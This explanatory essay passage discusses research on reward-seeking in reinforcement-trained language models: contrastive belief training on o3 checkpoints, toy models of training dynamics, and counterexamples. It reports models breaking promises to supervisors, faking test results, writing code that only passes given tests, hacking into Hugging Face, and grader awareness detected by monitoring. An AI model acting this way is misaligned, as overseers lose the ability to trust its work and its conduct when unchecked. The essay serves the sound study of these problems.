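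A system can exploit a score without having any concept of a score. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat-racing game that collected reward by going in circles and hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses the boat to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking means taking actions that earn a high reward but that the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on the conclusion. The boat's behavior was reward hacking without reward-seeking. A programming model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it notices that it could fake a test result but writes honest code because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the fake.

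The well-behaved programming model worries Meinke more than the boat does. Its good behavior depends on expecting someone to check, so it may behave differently when it expects no check or a poor one. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular action, and Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. That explanation is plausible, but one incident can't establish it.

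### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

The most direct evidence that more reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. The paper examines four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a single training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the o3 that the public used.

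A reward-seeker and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. They would behave differently only if they believed that the grader rewarded something else. Højmark and colleagues could not simply tell a model this in the prompt, because capable models suspect a test. In one case, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

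They changed the model's beliefs through further training instead. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if the belief were true. The documents described what somebody preferred but never how AI systems responded, so the model could not copy an AI system's behavior from the text.

Teaching a model only about the grader turned out to be misleading. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style and then adopts it, it may have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each model two opposite preferences at once. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The score is

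grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader prefers its opposite

If the first copy writes comprehensions 75% of the time and the second 25%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. Most comparisons use the log-odds of each rate r, ln(r / (1 − r)), instead of the rate itself, because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. On the log-odds scale, going from 95% to 99% is an increase of 1.65, about the same as going from 50% to 84%.

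The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a control, an invented European Union law. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. In every pair that included the grader, the average gap in its favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. In pairs without the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing documents, which should have widened all the gaps.

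The increase was clear on short Python exercises and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and mixed on real-world programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In its promise task, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

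| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Instead, they changed how much more honest it became when it learned that the grader valued honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the text about promises made honesty more salient. A second task, in which a model had to falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences, gave a similar result, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

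Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favored the grader for the version trained to please users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to that version's training, partly because gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader. This explanation is reasonable, but if a model can lean toward the grader beforehand, a positive gap alone doesn't prove that training produced reward-seeking. The growth of the gap over the o3 run is better evidence.

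The method measures whether a model acts on what it believes the grader wants, but not why. A model might aim only for a good score on the sentence in front of it, for its own sake, which is a bounded goal. Or it might aim for good scores to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue a lasting goal later, which is an unbounded one. The difference matters for Drexler's argument, but either motive could produce the numbers in the table.

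### When reward-seeking beats local skill

Turner's point that rewards need not produce a desire for reward leaves room for cases in which they do. The essay *Physics of RL* sets out a toy model of when this should happen. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't:

expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, s is their average reward, and l is the average reward of the rest, which the essay calls local skill. Training raises p whenever s is greater than l. Each kind of attempt also improves in proportion to how often the model makes it, and both can eventually reach the same maximum.

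A single environment is the closest case to a bounded service, and either reward-seeking or local skill can come to dominate there. In a simplified example with invented numbers, reward-seeking initially appears in one attempt in 1,000 and succeeds 80% of the time throughout training. Local skill starts with a 40% success rate and gains a fixed number of percentage points per round of training until it also reaches 80%. Each round multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by its success rate divided by that of local skill.

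| Points that local skill gains per round | Rounds until the two are equal | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 10 | 3% |
| 2 | 20 | 40% |
| 1 | 40 | 99.7% |

Once local skill catches up, training no longer favors either one, and the share of reward-seeking stays where it is. The outcome depends on whether the model learns the task before reward-seeking spreads. A service that handles similar requests and gets a clear score on each should learn quickly, which puts it near the top of the table.

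Reward-seeking can also become dominant without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it fast enough. This is difficult in a single environment. If only one attempt in 1,000 involves reward-seeking, the other 999 provide practice in local skill, so the model would have to learn about 1,000 times as much from each reward-seeking attempt to improve at both equally fast.

Training on more environments favors reward-seeking because asking what the grader will reward helps in all of them, while a trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless in the next. Suppose there are ten similar environments, and progress in one carries over to each of the others at half strength for the reward-seeking habit and at one hundredth strength for local skill. The habit then spreads 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast as with one environment, while local skill improves only 1.09 times as fast. Reward-seeking,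 which ended at 0.7% in the top row of the table, would now end at about 95%. Adding environments would not give it this advantage if local skill carried over equally well.

*Physics of RL* also includes simulations with varied environments. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments were needed for it to become dominant, but with enough variety it could do so even when it was initially very rare. This resembles the result of the earlier toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, in which variety favored internal search over tuned responses.

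The essay calls many of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that practice in doing the task never helps a model that is thinking about reward. It also ignores speed penalties, although reasoning about a grader takes tokens. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training environments favor whatever is generally useful, and the essay's model doesn't establish that reward-seeking is the most useful general habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that could do equally well in training.

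Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The Price equation, by contrast, gives the size of a trait's change but not its cause. Van der Weij and colleagues report confirming the framework in several reinforcement learning setups. Such measurements could help test the argument that variety in training favors reward-seeking. The o3 study can't settle that, because it followed a single run and did not vary the number of environments.

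### Models that did not follow the pattern

Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, wrote in December 2026 that models now become reward-seeking fairly consistently. Two days earlier, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) had reported a counterexample. vigji applied the method of Højmark and colleagues to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

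This was one person's course project, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable answers will make a model seek reward. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or too little variety in it, to start seeking reward. The toy model allows for both explanations, so it is hard to disprove until someone measures its quantities in a real training run.

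Model families also differ in how far a habit of cheating spreads. Redwood Research had trained two models to exploit tests, and Højmark and colleagues measured how much this increased the models' sensitivity to the grader. The average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, notes that this matches Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the cheating less deeply. A model can evidently learn to cheat on tests without becoming very sensitive to graders in general.

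Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write code that only passes the given tests, or play down problems in their work, to score well. The essay describes this misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent, and that description fits the mixed results across the o3 tasks better than a single, steady desire for reward does.

### Narrow services and specialized general models

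A service built from narrow data can't seek reward in Meinke's sense unless it can represent a grader. AlphaFold receives amino acid sequences and has no information about who scores its predictions or why. Drexler's argument from missing information works well here, and the o3 results don't count against it. Such a service can still exploit a faulty score, as the boat did, or pick up a habit that happens to go with good scores, as the arithmetic models did. Those failures come from the score and the data, and developers can look for them by testing the service on cases where the habit and the intended behavior lead to different answers.

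Most language services start from a general model, which was trained on much text about tests, graders and AI training. If broad reinforcement learning has already made that model a reward-seeker, specializing it may not undo this. Suppose half of its attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and developers then train it to translate contracts, where such reasoning neither helps nor hurts. In the simplified model, that share stays at half however long this training continues.

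Penalizing extra computing, as Drexler recommends, would help. If reasoning about the grader uses enough tokens to lower the reward by 1%, its share falls from one half to 1% in about 460 rounds. But a token penalty affects only reasoning that the model writes out. Højmark and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during reinforcement learning. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.
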